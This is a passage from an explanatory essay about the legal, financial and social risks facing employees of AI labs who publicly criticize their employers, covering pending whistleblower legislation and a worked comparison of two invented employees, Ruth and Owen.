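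The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not yet law. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Twenty-two organizations wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026 the bill was still in committee, with no hearing or amendment listed in PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The House has an identical bill, but if neither passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

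Neither measure would cover most of the criticism that made lab employees famous. Coxon wrote to the public rather than to an official, alleged no violation, and resigned, so there was no dismissal to reverse. Achiam objected to his company's legal tactics. The 2024 "right to warn" letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this by covering grave dangers even if no other law forbids them, but it protects only certain employees, and only when they report to certain recipients.

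Neither measure would help someone whose friends have dropped her. An employer takes on legal duties when it hires someone, and a judge can order it to reinstate her or pay the wages it owes. Nobody has a legal duty to stay friends with a critic or invite her to a party, and a law that forced people to be friendly would be intolerable even if it could work. A private funder can mostly choose its grantees as it likes, and the American constitution protects a stranger's right to call her a fool. The law does cover strangers who threaten, stalk or defame her, and a lab that encouraged its staff to harass a whistleblower might be liable.

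Winning in court doesn't always repair a career either, and it may not make colleagues willing to work with the whistleblower again. Hoke's *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be Ethical Resisters To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences* describes Carolyn Phinney, a researcher who won $1.246 million but was unemployed afterwards and suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder. The same article says that colleagues ostracized many scientists who reported misconduct.

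### Ruth and Owen

Two invented employees show how the ranking can reverse. Ruth joined a lab four months ago on a salary of $350,000. Her $1.2 million equity grant vests evenly over four years, except that the first six months' worth vests all at once in month six. Of her 15 close friends, one works at the lab and the rest are from university and a choir.

If Ruth publishes a harsh essay and the lab fires her, she loses the $1.2 million in equity she would have earned by staying, and her salary until she finds another job. She might also lose one friend, but the choir will probably take her side if its members hear about it.

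Ruth has a strong financial reason to wait. In two months she will have $150,000 of vested equity, and another $25,000 will vest each month after that. Because waiting another month always pays, an employee who plans to speak "after the cliff" may still be putting it off in year three. But if Ruth has already decided to quit, she will forfeit the unvested equity whether or not she publishes. In that case, she mainly loses a good reference and her chances at other labs by publishing the essay.

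Owen has worked at the same lab for six years. He has $5 million in vested equity and very little left to vest. Thirteen of his 15 close friends work at AI labs, and he shares a house with two of those thirteen.

If the lab fires Owen, he keeps the $5 million unless his contract has a clause like OpenAI's old one. He might not be able to spend it immediately, because a private company can limit when current and former staff sell their shares. But at $100,000 a year it would last him 50 years, before tax and ignoring any change in the share price. He is worried about the 13 friends and how breakfast would go the next morning.

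Ruth faces more formal than informal risk because she has hardly any friendships at stake. The reverse is true for Owen, who has hardly any money at stake. Neither comparison requires putting a dollar value on friendship. But someone with half her equity still to vest and half her friends at the lab would have to use her own judgment to weigh two serious losses that have no common unit.

Owen's ranking would have looked different at OpenAI in 2023. He would have had to choose between his $5 million and his right to criticize, and the money might have silenced him before he even considered his friends. By dropping that threat, OpenAI removed the largest financial deterrent for its longest-serving staff, who probably know the most about how it makes decisions. The remaining deterrents for people like Owen are largely social. His one other financial reason to hesitate doesn't depend on anyone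 punishing him. If his essay succeeded and cut the lab's value by 10%, he would lose $500,000.

One loss can also make another worse. Ruth's one friend at the lab may be the only person she knows who could recommend her to other AI companies. Suppose she would find a job in three months with his help and in nine without it. The extra six months would cost her $175,000 in salary. That sum doesn't include the loss of the friendship itself, which she might miss for other reasons. If her work visa depends on the job, dismissal could also force her to leave the country, and then she would see much less of the choir, even though its members have no quarrel with her.

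Owen's trouble would probably start at home. Suppose his housemates ask him to move out. He can afford another flat, but he also wants to found a small research group, and the people best qualified to join are the friends who have stopped answering his messages. He could pay strangers well to join instead, but funders who asked around about him would still hear from his old circle. He needs the funders' money less, though, than Kokotajlo would have if OpenAI had taken his shares.

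Money can also reduce the social costs of criticism, and friends can reduce the risk to a critic's job. Savings let a critic ignore a funder's disapproval, and a loyal colleague may make a manager less willing to retaliate, as the study of the military base suggests. Ruth can work out roughly how much protection a few more months will give her. Owen could spend those months making friends outside the labs, but he can't know whether they would be close enough to make up for losing the 13 he has.
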